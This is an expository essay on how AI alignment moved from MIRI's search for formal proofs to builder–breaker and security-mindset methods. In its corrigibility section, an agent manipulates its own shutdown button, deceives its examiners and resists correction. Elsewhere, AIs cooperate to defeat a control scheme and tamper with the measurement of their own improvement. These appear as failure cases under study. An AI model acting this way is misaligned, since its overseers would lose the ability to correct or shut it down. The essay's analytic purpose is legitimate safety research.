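# Worst-case and builder–breaker methods in AI alignment after the search for proofs

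## Formal proof as the early standard for safe AI, and its decline

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Most of it works like other engineering, in that researchers build something, measure how often it goes wrong and try to lower that rate. Some alignment researchers are stricter and reject a method for building safe AI as soon as someone can give a plausible account of how it leads to disaster. This account, called a failure story, must be consistent with current knowledge but need not be likely. The builder–breaker game is a research exercise that applies this rule. A builder proposes a method for training an AI, and a breaker describes a case in which the method fails. The builder must then repair the proposal or drop it.

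In the 2000s and early 2010s, a small group of researchers in the same field had a stricter aim. They hoped to prove mathematically that an AI able to rewrite its own code would keep its original goals. They never produced such a proof for a realistic system, and the hope faded. Whether the later rule is what remained of that aim without the mathematics depends on why those researchers wanted proof and what exactly they later dropped.

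### MIRI and Friendly AI

The group worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher and writer, founded in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024), the founders at first wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what he called the Friendly AI problem. The word "Friendly" came from his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, an early attempt to describe the design features and cognitive architecture that would make an AI benevolent.

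Yudkowsky had in mind a program that people would write with a clear understanding of how it worked, and that would then improve itself, rather than a neural network that acquires its abilities by training on large amounts of data. The difference matters because a proof needs a precise object. One can state a theorem about a program whose goal appears in its code as a formula, but it is much less clear what one would state about a network whose goals, if it has any, lie somewhere in billions of learned numbers.

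### Proof, testing and two kinds of worst case

A formal proof is a derivation from explicit axioms in which a machine can check every step. An informal argument is a set of reasons that should persuade a competent reader, who has to fill in the gaps. Most published mathematics is informal. Testing means running a system on some cases and drawing conclusions about the rest. A guarantee is a reason to believe that a system is safe in every case of a stated class, including untested ones. A formal proof can provide a guarantee, and so can a good enough informal argument, though with less certainty.

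Suppose L(x) measures the harm a system does when it receives the input x. An average-case standard limits the expected loss E[L(x)] over inputs x drawn from a distribution D. A worst-case standard limits the maximum loss, max L(x), over all x in a set S. A system can meet the first standard and fail the second. For example, if a system does harm of size 1 on one input in a million and no harm otherwise, its average loss is 0.000001 and its worst-case loss is 1. A hundred thousand random tests would miss the fault about nine times in ten, but an attacker who chooses the inputs has no reason to draw them from D.

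"Worst case" can mean two things when a system is trained. A worst case over inputs concerns a fixed system, which must behave acceptably on every input it could receive. A worst case over learned models concerns a training method, which must work whatever kind of model it produces. Developers do not directly choose that model, which depends on the data, random starting values and facts about learning that nobody fully understands. Suppose a company trains one model and verifies that it behaves acceptably on every possible input. That model meets the standard over inputs. If the company then runs the same method at a larger scale and gets a model that deceives its examiners, the method fails the standard over learned models, even though the first model passed.

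MIRI's proof programme concerned another class of cases: all the successor programs a self-modifying AI might write, and all the actions those successors might take.

### Why self-modification seemed to call for proof

Yudkowsky gave the reason for seeking proofs most clearly in a September 2005 mailing-list comment. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI in the early 2010s, reproduced it in MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013). Yudkowsky's model was computer chip verification. He wrote that no algorithm could prove a processor design correct unaided in a reasonable time, but that a machine can verify the proof when engineers choose the intermediate lemmas. He did not claim that such proofs are certain, since the axioms might be inconsistent. He valued them because, if the axioms are consistent, one can trust a derivation with ten thousand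 steps as much as one with ten, since the extra steps add no separate chances of error.

Even a small risk per rewrite becomes large when an AI rewrites itself many times. Suppose an AI rewrites itself 10,000 times, and each rewrite has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of corrupting its goals. The chance that the goals survive every rewrite is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. After 50,000 rewrites it is below 1%. To keep the chance of survival at 99% over 10,000 rewrites, the risk per rewrite would have to fall to about one in a million. Establishing a rate that low by testing, with 95% confidence, would take about three million trials without a failure. Those trials would have to be finished before the AI made changes that no tester had anticipated.

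Now suppose the AI accepts a rewrite only with a valid, machine-checked proof that the rewrite preserves its goals. The goals could still be lost if the axioms are false or the checker has a bug, but all the rewrites share this one risk. If the risk is 1%, the goals have a 99% chance of surviving, whether the AI makes ten rewrites or ten thousand.

Yudkowsky made the point more technically in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, his June 2013 announcement of a paper on self-modification. He wrote that the case for "something-like-proof" came from the requirement that no self-modification add a significant independent probability of catastrophe, rather than from a wish for absolute safety. Statistical testing, such as scoring a program's average fitness on sample problems, was therefore unsuitable for changes that could corrupt the AI's goals. Later summaries tend to omit two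 limits on his claim. It applied only to certain types of self-modification during some stages of development, and it relied on those changes taking place inside a computer chip, which is far more predictable than the outside world.

The calculation also assumes that failures are independent and that corruption is permanent, and both assumptions can be questioned. An AI whose goals have drifted slightly might notice and repair the damage, or its developers might. The reliability of long proofs also depends on a machine having checked them. Gwern Branwen's *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* collects errors by human mathematicians. It cites the mathematician Richard Hamming, who attributed to Ralph Boas, an editor of *Mathematical Reviews*, the view that most new results in the papers under review were true but perhaps half of the proofs were wrong. Branwen admits that the evidence is anecdotal,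 but when only people check a proof, each step again carries a risk of error. Branwen is somewhat reassured that flawed proofs mostly have true conclusions, which suggests that mathematicians have good intuitions about what is true, but there is little reason to expect equally good intuitions about the behaviour of machines that nobody has yet built.

### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

The paper Yudkowsky announced in 2013 reported his research with Marcello Herreshoff on "tiling" agents. These agents approve the construction of successors very similar to themselves, including in their goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. A theorem of mathematical logic obstructs the most straightforward way to build such an agent.

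Suppose an agent, A, performs an action only if it can prove in a formal theory T that the action is safe. T might consist of ordinary arithmetic plus some axioms about A's surroundings. A considers writing a successor, B, which is faster and cleverer but follows the same rule with the same theory. Because B is cleverer, A cannot work out in advance everything B will do, so it has to approve B as a whole. A would naturally reason that whatever B does will be safe, because B will act only after proving in T that its action is safe.

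To reach the "therefore", A needs the principle that if T proves a statement P, then P is true. A has only T to reason with, so it must derive that principle inside T. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, blocks the derivation. For any theory T that contains enough arithmetic, if T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P. If T proved the principle for every statement, it would prove it for 0 = 1, and would therefore prove that 0 = 1. T would then be inconsistent, and its proofs of safety would be worthless.

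Certifying only statements of the form "this action by B is safe" does not help A either. By the same theorem, T can prove that a proof of such a statement in T implies the statement only if T can prove the statement itself. A would therefore have to prove the safety of B's actions one by one, which it cannot do for a successor cleverer than itself. A could instead approve a successor that relies on a weaker theory, one whose reliability T can prove. But that successor would need a still weaker theory for its own successor, so each generation would rely on a weaker theory than the last. Researchers call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

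Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around it, though by their own account these only partly addressed the underlying puzzle. They extended the formalism to deterministic environments that the agent knows incompletely, and very crudely to probabilistic ones. They left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should decide whether to modify itself. Yudkowsky conceded that the content was "very far off from how a realistic AI would work", but defended it by analogy with chess. Knowing how to play perfectly with infinite computing power is not enough to build a working chess computer, but he argued that someone who cannot describe even that method is confused about the game and has no hope of building one.

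One commenter on the announcement objected that there might be ten billion models of AI about as likely as this one, in which case work on any single model would almost certainly prove irrelevant. Yudkowsky replied that a first formalisation is useful because it lets people say precisely what it cannot do. This is a fair defence of the paper as exploratory mathematics, but it does not address the commenter's worry about what sort of AI would be built. That worry proved well founded, since the leading systems of the following decade came from training neural networks.

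A small amount of work on the problem has continued since. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong did not show that such agents tile, but the paper sketches basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

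### What MIRI said proof could deliver

MIRI's critics often thought it was promising certainty. Muehlhauser wrote his 2013 essay to deny this, using evidence from cryptography, where "provably secure" had become a selling point.

In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could decrypt messages in his system without the key could also factor a large number. The system's security still depended on factoring being hard, which nobody had proved. Rabin's proof also did not cover everything an attacker might do. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an adversary who tricked the user into decrypting a text of the adversary's choosing could break the whole system much more easily. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher attacked an early version of RSA, another widely used cipher, by studying the error messages that came back after failed attempts. Other attackers have measured the power a computer draws, or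 the radiation it gives off, while it encrypts. Proofs can also be wrong. In 2007 Boldyreva and colleagues published a type of digital signature with a security proof, and two years later Hwang and colleagues broke it. The four-page proof of one theorem contained an error that nobody had caught.

From this Muehlhauser concluded that no system can be provably secure, safe or friendly in the strongest sense, because one can never be sure that the formal specification captures everything that matters or that the proof is free of error. A proof still gives more confidence than one could otherwise have. Friendliness seemed to him much harder to specify than security or safety, because specifying it involves a lot of philosophy.

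Muehlhauser then made a much stronger claim in the other direction about something as complex as Friendly AI: "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work." The essay contains little argument for this beyond the size of the stakes. Yudkowsky's argument about accumulating risk comes closest to supporting it, but covers only systems that rewrite themselves many times without any chance of repair. It doesn't justify "definitely" for a system that developers train, test and then leave alone. Muehlhauser softened the claim in a note, saying that MIRI did not expect to verify a whole AI and that perhaps only a top layer of control would need to be open to proof.

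Muehlhauser thought that when Yudkowsky spoke of provable friendliness, he probably meant proofs about the AI's internal structure, not about its behaviour in the physical world. Such a proof might establish that version 2 of a program uses the same criterion of choice as version 1. It would not establish that the criterion is a good one, or that the program's picture of the world is accurate enough for the criterion to pick out the right actions. Even a complete success would therefore have guaranteed only that the AI's goals were preserved through self-modification. Yudkowsky thought this guarantee was indispensable. In a December 2008 post that Muehlhauser quotes, he wrote that "the only way I can see" to create a Friendly AI was for programmers to design a mind with strong insight, and for that mind to modify itself in a provably correct or provably noncatastrophic way.

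### Proposals that MIRI broke

An AI that protects its goals will tend to resist correction, which is dangerous if the goals are wrong. MIRI also worked on this problem, and its approach looks much like the later builder–breaker game.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked for an agent that would cooperate when its programmers tried to correct it. They reduced the problem to a toy case with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, but should neither prevent nor cause the press. It should build only successors that also shut down when the button is pressed. Otherwise it should do its ordinary task.

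The obvious design gives the agent its ordinary utility function, U_N, until someone presses the button, and then a different function, U_S, that rewards shutting down. This fails because the agent has a reason to stop people from reaching the button if shutdown yields too little utility, and a reason to get the button pressed if it yields too much, perhaps by misbehaving until its programmers become alarmed.

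A cleverer design balances the two sides. It goes back to Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, who imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator and an AI with no stake in whether the guard pressed it. In the version that Soares and colleagues examined, the agent receives U_N if nobody presses the button, and U_S plus a correction term f if somebody does. For each action a, the correction is

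f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a].

The correction makes the agent's expected utility the same whether or not the button is pressed. Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent shuts down on command and won't accept any loss, however small, to change the probability that the button is pressed.

They then found a counterexample involving a coin toss. Suppose U_N is worth 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that only watches the toss expects 5. But it could first build a mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected value of U_N given no press is 10. The correction term raises the agent's payoff when the button is pressed to 10 as well. The agent now expects 10 instead of 5, so it builds the arm and has itself shut down whenever the coin lands tails.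 In a richer setting, an agent that cannot reach its button might commit itself to destructive acts after any disappointment, so that its alarmed programmers would press the button.

The design's second fault is that an agent writing software for heavy machinery will accept no inconvenience to make the machines obey a shutdown command. This holds however severely U_S penalises machines that keep running, because the correction compensates the agent in advance for that penalty. Soares and colleagues noted that Armstrong's own version avoids this fault but produces an agent that acts on incorrect beliefs and takes bad gambles.

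The researchers did not expect a real AI to encounter a coin and a button-pressing arm, but they rejected the design because the example showed that it contained an incentive to manipulate the button. They had no worked counterexample to the simpler idea of adding penalties for deception to the agent's goals, but they rejected that too. The agent would still be searching for ways to mislead people that the penalty did not cover, and they thought it unwise to build "a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot", even if the search seemed certain to fail.

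So by 2015 MIRI was using proof at least as much to find faults in designs as to certify them. The paper defines the agent's utility function explicitly, so the failure can be derived in a few lines of algebra. In builder–breaker work on trained models, a breaker who attacks a training method usually cannot derive the failure, because nobody knows what model the training will produce, and has to argue that a bad one is plausible.

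### The change of strategy

MIRI's retreat from proof took about a decade, and each stage gave up something different.

Some people close to MIRI saw the main difficulty from the start. In Open Philanthropy's *10-27-2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), one participant guessed that the easiest and fastest route to human-level AI was "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", which would have a very different architecture from anything built with safety in mind from the ground up. MIRI continued its work on foundations anyway, but proof about successors became one topic among several. Its 2014 research agenda, Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, includes "Vingean reflection" (the problem of trusting a successor whose actions one cannot predict, which is where the Löbian obstacle arises) alongside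 decision theory, realistic models of the world, uncertainty about mathematical facts, designs that tolerate error, and the specification of values.

By 2018 the stated purpose had changed too. In the *2018 Update*, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, described the aim as "deconfusion", by which he meant becoming able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. Solutions to the foundational problems would give future developers a clear view of the problem, but would not directly tell them how to build a safe AI. This is very different from the claim that a design without a proof is sure to fail. MIRI also reported new research directions, begun the year before, in which engineers wrote software to test the researchers' intuitions and looked for new foundations of optimisation to replace gradient descent, the procedure used to train neural networks. The older work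 remained "a major focus", and Soares mentioned that he had stumbled on a solution to the original tiling problem. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), from the same phase, Demski and Garrabrant described their work as an informal survey of the obstacles to formalising good reasoning for agents that are part of the world they reason about.

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the search for a practical alternative to gradient descent, begun in 2017, had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether the fault lay in the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Work on agent foundations continued, and the same update singles out two new mathematical frameworks as the institute's most interesting public research of the year, although readers are likely to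 take "largely failed" as describing the whole proof programme.

The last change took place in 2023. MIRI announced in January 2024 that policy and public communication would now probably rank above research. The institute thought it very unlikely that alignment research would progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, and it wanted governments to agree to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) repeats this pessimism about solving alignment in time and expresses somewhat more hope for international agreements. Lisa Thiergart, a member of the staff, disagreed in a note to the January announcement, arguing that research remained MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term. In August 2024 Abram Demski, one of the main contributors to the mathematical work, announced on LessWrong that he was leaving MIRI and looking for funding. That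 December a member of the communications team told a user of the Effective Altruism Forum that MIRI still did some alignment research, "though much less than before".

By 2018, MIRI had stopped expecting its mathematics to lead directly to a safe design. In 2020 it gave up its main attempt to build AI on a basis other than gradient descent, and in 2023 it stopped treating technical research as its priority. It did not come to think that unproven designs are good enough. Its leaders' pessimism in 2024 is what one would expect if they still held something close to Muehlhauser's harsh claim but no longer believed that anyone would meet the condition in time. Others have since advocated proof as a practical programme, including Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro in *Provably safe systems* (2023).

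### Evidence of inheritance

The easiest links to find between this programme and the later worst-case methods are people. Yudkowsky later wrote dialogues about "security mindset" that keep the strictness of the old standard but drop the proofs. Paul Christiano, who later developed the search for training methods with no plausible failure story, attended the November 2012 workshop where MIRI's researchers refined the tiling results. He therefore knew the proof programme from the inside, though this doesn't establish that he took his method from it.

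An explicit acknowledgement of what was borrowed would be better evidence. A researcher might credit MIRI with the worry about deceptive AI but have learned elsewhere how to test a proposal against it. The two demands also cover different cases and call for different evidence. MIRI wanted a positive reason, as strong as a theorem, to believe that goals would survive self-modification, whereas a breaker wants there to be no plausible story in which training produces a dangerous model. Both demands are severe, but that alone is a weak sign that they are related.

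The two programmes may resemble each other because both drew on cryptography, without either having grown out of the other. Cryptographers had long designed schemes to withstand a worst-case adversary and discarded a scheme after one successful attack. Christiano credits their field as an influence, and Muehlhauser took his examples of failed proofs from it.

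## Security mindset as a standard without proof

Yudkowsky used the practice of cryptographers and other security engineers as a model for work on AI. He also borrowed the term "security mindset", which he credits to the cryptographer Bruce Schneier.

Schneier (2008) argued in *The Security Mindset* that good engineers think about how to make things work, while people with the security mindset think about how to make them fail. His first example was a toy ant farm that came with a card for ordering ants by post. A friend was surprised that ants could be mailed, but Schneier found it more interesting that the company would send live ants to any address written on the card. He thought this habit of mind was far harder to teach than cryptography or safecracking, though he praised a University of Washington course that was trying to teach it. One student there had collected her car from a dealership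 by giving only her last name, and then considered how a thief might do the same.

In the comments on the essay, several readers objected that good engineers study failure too. Pat Cahalan replied that engineers mostly study failures that nobody plans, such as those caused by a flood or a lightning strike, while security professionals study failures that an intelligent opponent causes on purpose. Cahalan also thought the engineer's advice was often more useful, because accidents can be far more common than attacks. Anyone who applies the security mindset to AI therefore has to explain why AI failures would resemble attacks when nobody is attacking.

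### Searches that find rare failures

Before Yudkowsky's talk at Stanford in May 2016, Luke Muehlhauser had compared AI risk with computer security in a post that MIRI credits in its notes to the talk. In the talk, which MIRI's *AI Alignment* reproduces in abridged form, Yudkowsky compared alignment to rocketry, because running an algorithm at a smarter-than-human level puts it under stresses that ordinary use does not. He also compared it to building a space probe, because engineers may be unable to reach and repair the system after a failure. His comparison to cryptography was looser, because an AI might search for a way around its safeguards only if it had gone wrong.

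Yudkowsky also had the audience practise finding failures. Suppose a robot has to fill a cauldron while changing as little else as possible. Write xᵢ(a) for the state of the i-th thing in the robot's model of the world if it takes action a, and xᵢ(Ø) for the state of the same thing if the robot does nothing. The designers could then subtract from the robot's score the total

Σᵢ ‖xᵢ(a) − xᵢ(Ø)‖.

Yudkowsky gave his listeners fifteen seconds to think of a fault and then offered three. A robot with this penalty that cured someone's cancer would have a reason to make sure the patient still died, to keep the death statistics unchanged. It might rearrange the atmosphere as it liked, because weather is chaotic and any action will eventually move the air molecules somewhere else. It might also trick people into thinking it had done nothing.

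Testing might not expose such faults. Yudkowsky compared relying on it to judging one barrel of balls by a sample from another. Developers who watch a weak AI behave well have sampled the first barrel, but a smarter AI is the second because it can consider more options. If they forbid a smile-maximising AI from giving people heroin, a smarter version may stimulate the brain's own opiates instead.

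*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (Yudkowsky, 2017) quantifies the difference between hitting a flaw by accident and searching for one. It is the first of two fictional dialogues from November 2017, and *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* followed a day later. In both, a security professional called Coral, who largely speaks for Yudkowsky, teaches a philanthropist called Amber.

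Coral imagines a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, or 8,000 bits, so there are 2^8000 possible inputs, roughly 10^2400. Suppose that 10^100 of them make the program misbehave, which is one input in 10^2300. A computer receiving a billion random inputs a second would take about 10^2291 seconds to receive a bad one. The universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old.

An attacker who understands the program can work out from the code what the bad inputs have in common, so one attempt may be enough, with no need to try inputs at random. For example, if the programmer forgot to limit the length of an entry, the attacker can write one so long that it spills into neighbouring memory and makes the computer run the attacker's own code.

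Amber concludes that the trouble is a clever adversary, but Coral corrects her and says it is optimisation, meaning any process that systematically selects for particular outcomes and so pushes a system into states its designers never considered. This is how Yudkowsky explains how AI could fail as if under attack. Training selects among possible networks and a capable AI selects among possible plans, so a powerful search can happen without a human enemy. The calculation shows that a search can find what chance never would, but the claim that training searches in a harmful direction needs a separate argument.

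### Removing assumptions instead of blocking attacks

Yudkowsky divides the security mindset into two skills, a division he says is his own. The first, "ordinary paranoia", is imagining attacks, including strange ones, and blocking each one. The second, harder skill is noticing what the designers assume when they call a system safe, and changing the system so that they no longer need the assumption.

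His main example is a computer that checks passwords. An ordinarily paranoid programmer imagines a thief reading the password file, and encrypts it. But the computer must keep the decryption key somewhere, and the thief may find that too. Amber suggests hiding the key and the file in separate places, and Coral asks why she wouldn't use seven keys in seven places.

If a thief has a one in ten chance of finding each of seven keys, and the chances are independent, the chance of finding all seven is one in ten million. But a thief who discovers how to read the whole disk gets all seven together. If the chance of that is one in a hundred, extra keys can't bring the risk below one in a hundred. The special code that hides the keys may even contain the bug that lets the thief in.

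The better solution is to store a hash of the password instead of the password itself. A hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute and extremely hard to reverse. When a user types a password, the computer hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who reads the file learns nothing that the login page will accept, so the designers no longer have to assume that the file is secret. Coral would still protect the file as a second line of defence. She would also add a "salt", random text mixed into each password before hashing, to give users with weak passwords some protection.

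A second example comes from Princeton CITP's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a 2008 response to Schneier's essay. Companies were sending customers email from an address at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own. Someone registered the domain and received replies and bounced messages, some of which contained bank account details and information about military bases in Iraq. A company could have prevented this by foreseeing it or, without foreseeing it, by following a rule that it must control every address it used.

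Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to an AI that might improve itself overnight while its operators are away. When told that such rapid improvement was unlikely, he replied that the designers should not have to guess, and that the AI should suspend itself after a set amount of improvement until a programmer had checked it. For similar reasons, he prefers a list of permitted methods to a list of forbidden ones. Operators can then take their time approving each new method, rather than having to stop a bad one, which they may be too slow to do.

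He goes further and argues that an AI is badly designed if it would hurt people if it suddenly gained unlimited power, even if it never will. Such an AI's search for plans is already a search for ways to do harm, and the search fails only because the AI lacks the ability. MIRI's 2015 paper on corrigibility rejected penalties for deception for much the same reason.

These designs also make assumptions. The overnight rule works only if the designers can measure improvement and the AI does not tamper with the measurement. Yudkowsky accepts that the system may not work as intended, but he considers this better than a system that hurts people even when it works as intended.

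### The safety story

Designers can remove an assumption only if they know they are making it. Near the end of the first dialogue, Coral suggests an exercise for finding unnoticed assumptions, though she admits it is a wild guess at how to train the harder skill. The designer writes down the "safety story", the reasons for believing the system is secure, and restates it as neutral facts, without words that express what the designer wants to happen. The designer then asks of each statement, "Do I really believe that?"

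Amber first claims that nobody can guess a user's password. Asked why, she says that the password is too hard to guess, and then that it has enough entropy. Coral rejects "too hard" and "enough" because both depend on what the designer wants. She wants two numerical claims instead, that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy and that no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses.

A password with 50 bits of entropy is as hard to guess as a random choice among 2^50 (about 1.126 × 10^15) equally likely possibilities. A trillion different guesses would therefore succeed with probability 10^12 / 2^50, or about 1 in 1,126.

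Coral then breaks the second claim into three smaller ones: the system rejects attempts less than one second apart, the attack lasts less than a month, and the attacker opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once. A 30-day month has 2,592,000 seconds, so the attacker makes at most 2,592,000 × 300,000 guesses, or about 7.8 × 10^11, which is safely below a trillion.

Writing the claims down lets other people find flaws in them. The figure of 1 in 1,126 applies to one attacker. If a thousand attackers each made a trillion guesses at a different password, the chance that at least one would get in is about 59%. The limit of one guess a second also applies only to attackers who use the login page. A commenter called daozaich, who used to work as a security consultant, pointed out that a thief who steals the file of hashes can test guesses elsewhere without that limit. At a billion guesses a second,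 the thief would try all 2^50 possibilities in 13 days. Coral recommended hashing to protect against this kind of theft, but her two claims don't cover it.

The claim about entropy is also hard to check, because entropy depends on how the user chose the password, and the website receives only the password. A commenter on the second dialogue observed that a program picking random strings of letters and digits could happen to produce "password123", and that a server could not determine whether it had. These faults count in favour of the exercise, because nobody could have found them in the statement that the password is too hard to guess.

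Yudkowsky says he proposed the exercise because he was attempting something similar for AI. He wanted to replace "I believe my AGI won't want to kill anyone" (AGI is artificial general intelligence) with statements that someone could examine. His example, outlined below, concerns a neural network trained by gradient descent, which adjusts the network's numerical weights step by step to reduce a measure of error, L.

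1. Some possible settings of the weights would work out how to kill the programmers.
2. Gradient descent on L will reach only settings within a region Q, all of which have the properties P.
3. No setting with the properties P would work out how to kill the programmers.

If these statements are all true, training will not produce a network that works out how to kill the programmers. That conclusion follows trivially, so the argument depends on whether the second and third statements are true. Yudkowsky does not specify L, Q or P, and nobody knew how to. He also concedes that the wording still contains too much goal-laden language.

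Even so, the template sets a worst-case standard for learned models, and a critic can answer it with a failure story about a dangerous network that gradient descent might plausibly reach.

### What separates a safety story from a proof

According to LessWrong's summary page on *security mindset*, a system needs a strong positive argument that it is secure, with as few assumptions as possible, each very certain, and a meaningful guarantee as its conclusion. MIRI had wanted much the same from a proof. Coral also wants one central defence that should simply hold, with any others in reserve. She says that if an amateur applies twenty weak ciphers in sequence, thinking one of them will surely survive, an intern at the US National Security Agency would break them all in an afternoon.

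A safety story has no formal derivation, so the number of its premises matters more. In Yudkowsky's older argument for machine-checked proof, a long derivation was as trustworthy as a short one. In a safety story, every premise is another chance to be wrong. Ten independent premises that are each 99% certain have about a 90% chance of all being true, and fifty have about a 61% chance. But simplicity is only a means of avoiding false premises, and Coral would take two true assumptions over one false one.

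A proof checker rejects a derivation that needs an unstated premise, but a safety story has no comparable check. Coral's arithmetic about passwords was correct even though she had left out the possibility of a stolen file. However, a safety story can include facts about users, thieves and hardware that a formal proof may leave outside its model. Several of the cryptographic proofs that Muehlhauser discussed failed in practice because their models omitted such facts.

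No machine can find the missing premise, so people other than the designer have to look for it. Cryptographers say that anyone can design a cipher he cannot break himself, so a designer's failure to find a flaw is weak evidence that there is none. The page *AI safety mindset* applies this saying to alignment. It criticises people who would control superintelligent AIs by setting them against one another for not considering, unless prompted, how the AIs might cooperate to defeat the scheme.

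Yudkowsky valued mathematics partly because it makes ideas easier to refute. In the 2016 talk he advised researchers to ask how they would solve a problem with unlimited computing power, since the answer would be simple enough to put on a whiteboard, where a colleague could say it was wrong. He recalled that Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of self-modifying AI, once proposed that an AI should aim to increase the compression of data from its environment, as science and art do. This proposal was easier to refute than a vaguer one would have been. Yudkowsky objected from the audience that the AI could do far better by building a device that encrypts streams of ones and zeros and then reveals the key.

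The talk also covered MIRI's work on stable self-modification, so Yudkowsky was recommending the cryptographer's caution while the institute was still working on proofs. The security mindset and the search for proofs coexisted at MIRI for years, so the demand for an argument that could withstand determined criticism was already there when hope of a proof faded.

### The logistic success curve

In the second dialogue, Amber has invested in a company planning to build drones that buy and sell goods in countries with poor markets. Its head, Mr Topaz, intends to think about security once a prototype works. Amber worries that people might trick the drones into handing over money, but he answers that of course the company won't program them to give money to just anyone. Amber asks Coral to advise him, since raising the chance of a secure product even from 0% to 10% would be worth a lot.

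Coral replies that chances of success often follow a logistic curve. If x is the logarithm of the odds in favour of success, the probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Good advice multiplies the odds of success by some factor, which adds a fixed amount to the log-odds x, but the effect on the probability p depends on the starting point. Coral puts the odds against Topaz at 1,000,000 to 1. Advice that multiplied his odds of success by five would improve them to 200,000 to 1 against, raising his chance from 0.0001% to 0.0005%. For a project that starts with a 15% chance, the same fivefold improvement in the odds raises the chance to about 47%.

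The arithmetic is correct, but the pessimism comes entirely from the starting odds. Coral infers those odds from Topaz's attitude and from the rarity of people with the security mindset. One commenter asked whether she could make a million predictions like this and be wrong only once. The curve itself implies that help is extremely valuable to a project with a moderate chance of success, so it gives no reason for despair.

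Coral also denies that anyone can add security to a finished product. She expects a secure version of a novel system to take at least 50% longer or two years longer to develop, whichever is less, and calls this estimate very optimistic. She thinks no method will remove the difference, because people can always turn a fast, careful method into a faster, careless one. In *Security Mindset* (2022), the writer elspood, who has worked in computer security since 2000, supports part of this from experience, arguing that developers will not get a security feature by accident if they do not deliberately design it into the system.

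### "AGI Ruin" and the 2025 book

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) is much bleaker than the dialogues, yet its standard for success sounds lax. Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept a powerful AI that carried out one task of decisive importance with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He did not ask for provable alignment, a perfect match with human values or certainty that an AI would kill nobody. He argued that existing techniques would not meet even this standard, and that developers had to succeed on their first critical try. He also wrote that he did not know how to teach others to notice lethal problems unprompted, an ability he thought was probably related to the security mindset.

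Yudkowsky can tolerate a risk of nearly 50% and still reject a method over one plausible failure, because he sees the failure story as evidence of a general lack of understanding. The probability of that particular failure matters less. In the first dialogue, Coral praises the developers of OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, for treating any bug that might crash the system as a critical hole. A crash may do little harm, but it proves that the developers were mistaken about how their system works, and they cannot know what else follows from the mistake.

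The OpenBSD example needs a correction. The commenter Vadim Fomin reported that, according to a friend who follows the project, OpenBSD often crashes programs on purpose. For example, a program can declare which functions it needs, and the system stops it if it tries to use any others. Coral's reasoning still applies to crashes the developers did not intend.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares presented the case to general readers. Adler's review of the book dwells on the comparison with space probes. Engineers can only approximate Martian conditions before a landing, which seems to be why the Mars Polar Lander was lost. According to the book, keeping a superintelligence under control would be harder than the most difficult space mission. Yudkowsky and Soares also compare the problem to computer security, because attackers seek out edge cases that ordinary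 use would never reach.

The comparisons with computer security and space probes support different parts of the argument. In computer security, attackers search for rare flaws, but software companies usually survive an attack and repair the flaw afterwards. Nobody is searching for a space probe's weak points, though the probe may be impossible to repair. Yudkowsky's standard is most convincing when something is searching for flaws and they can't be repaired after a failure. Much of the criticism from people who know the security business concerns the second condition.

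### Objections from security practice

A commenter on the second dialogue who had worked for a consultancy on identity theft asked whether lax security is a mistake. The commenter wrote that thieves already hold most people's credit card details, but banks refund the victims, and fraud costs the banks a tiny fraction of their yearly expenses. The banks would go out of business if losses grew a hundredfold, but they consider this unlikely and spend accordingly. The commenter argued that if every vulnerability were as dangerous as security experts suggest, the financial system would be about to collapse.

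Someone replied that finding several small holes should make a company less sure that the holes will stay small, and that other companies' lack of concern is no comfort when they have no reason to worry. Coral herself thinks it sensible to fix bugs as they appear in software that handles no money or valuable data and cannot injure anyone. She also asks whether Amber's company could refund every customer if it lost all the goods in transit on one day, and whether it checks paper receipts daily. She would evidently be less strict if the worst possible loss were limited and the company would notice it in time. Banks are in roughly that position. The main disagreement is whether AI developers are too, which the practices of banks cannot settle.

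Security experts may also exaggerate, because people are more likely to remember an expert who dismissed an attack that later succeeded than one who warned of an attack that never came. This gives experts an incentive to list every conceivable danger, which makes their alarm weaker evidence of a real problem.

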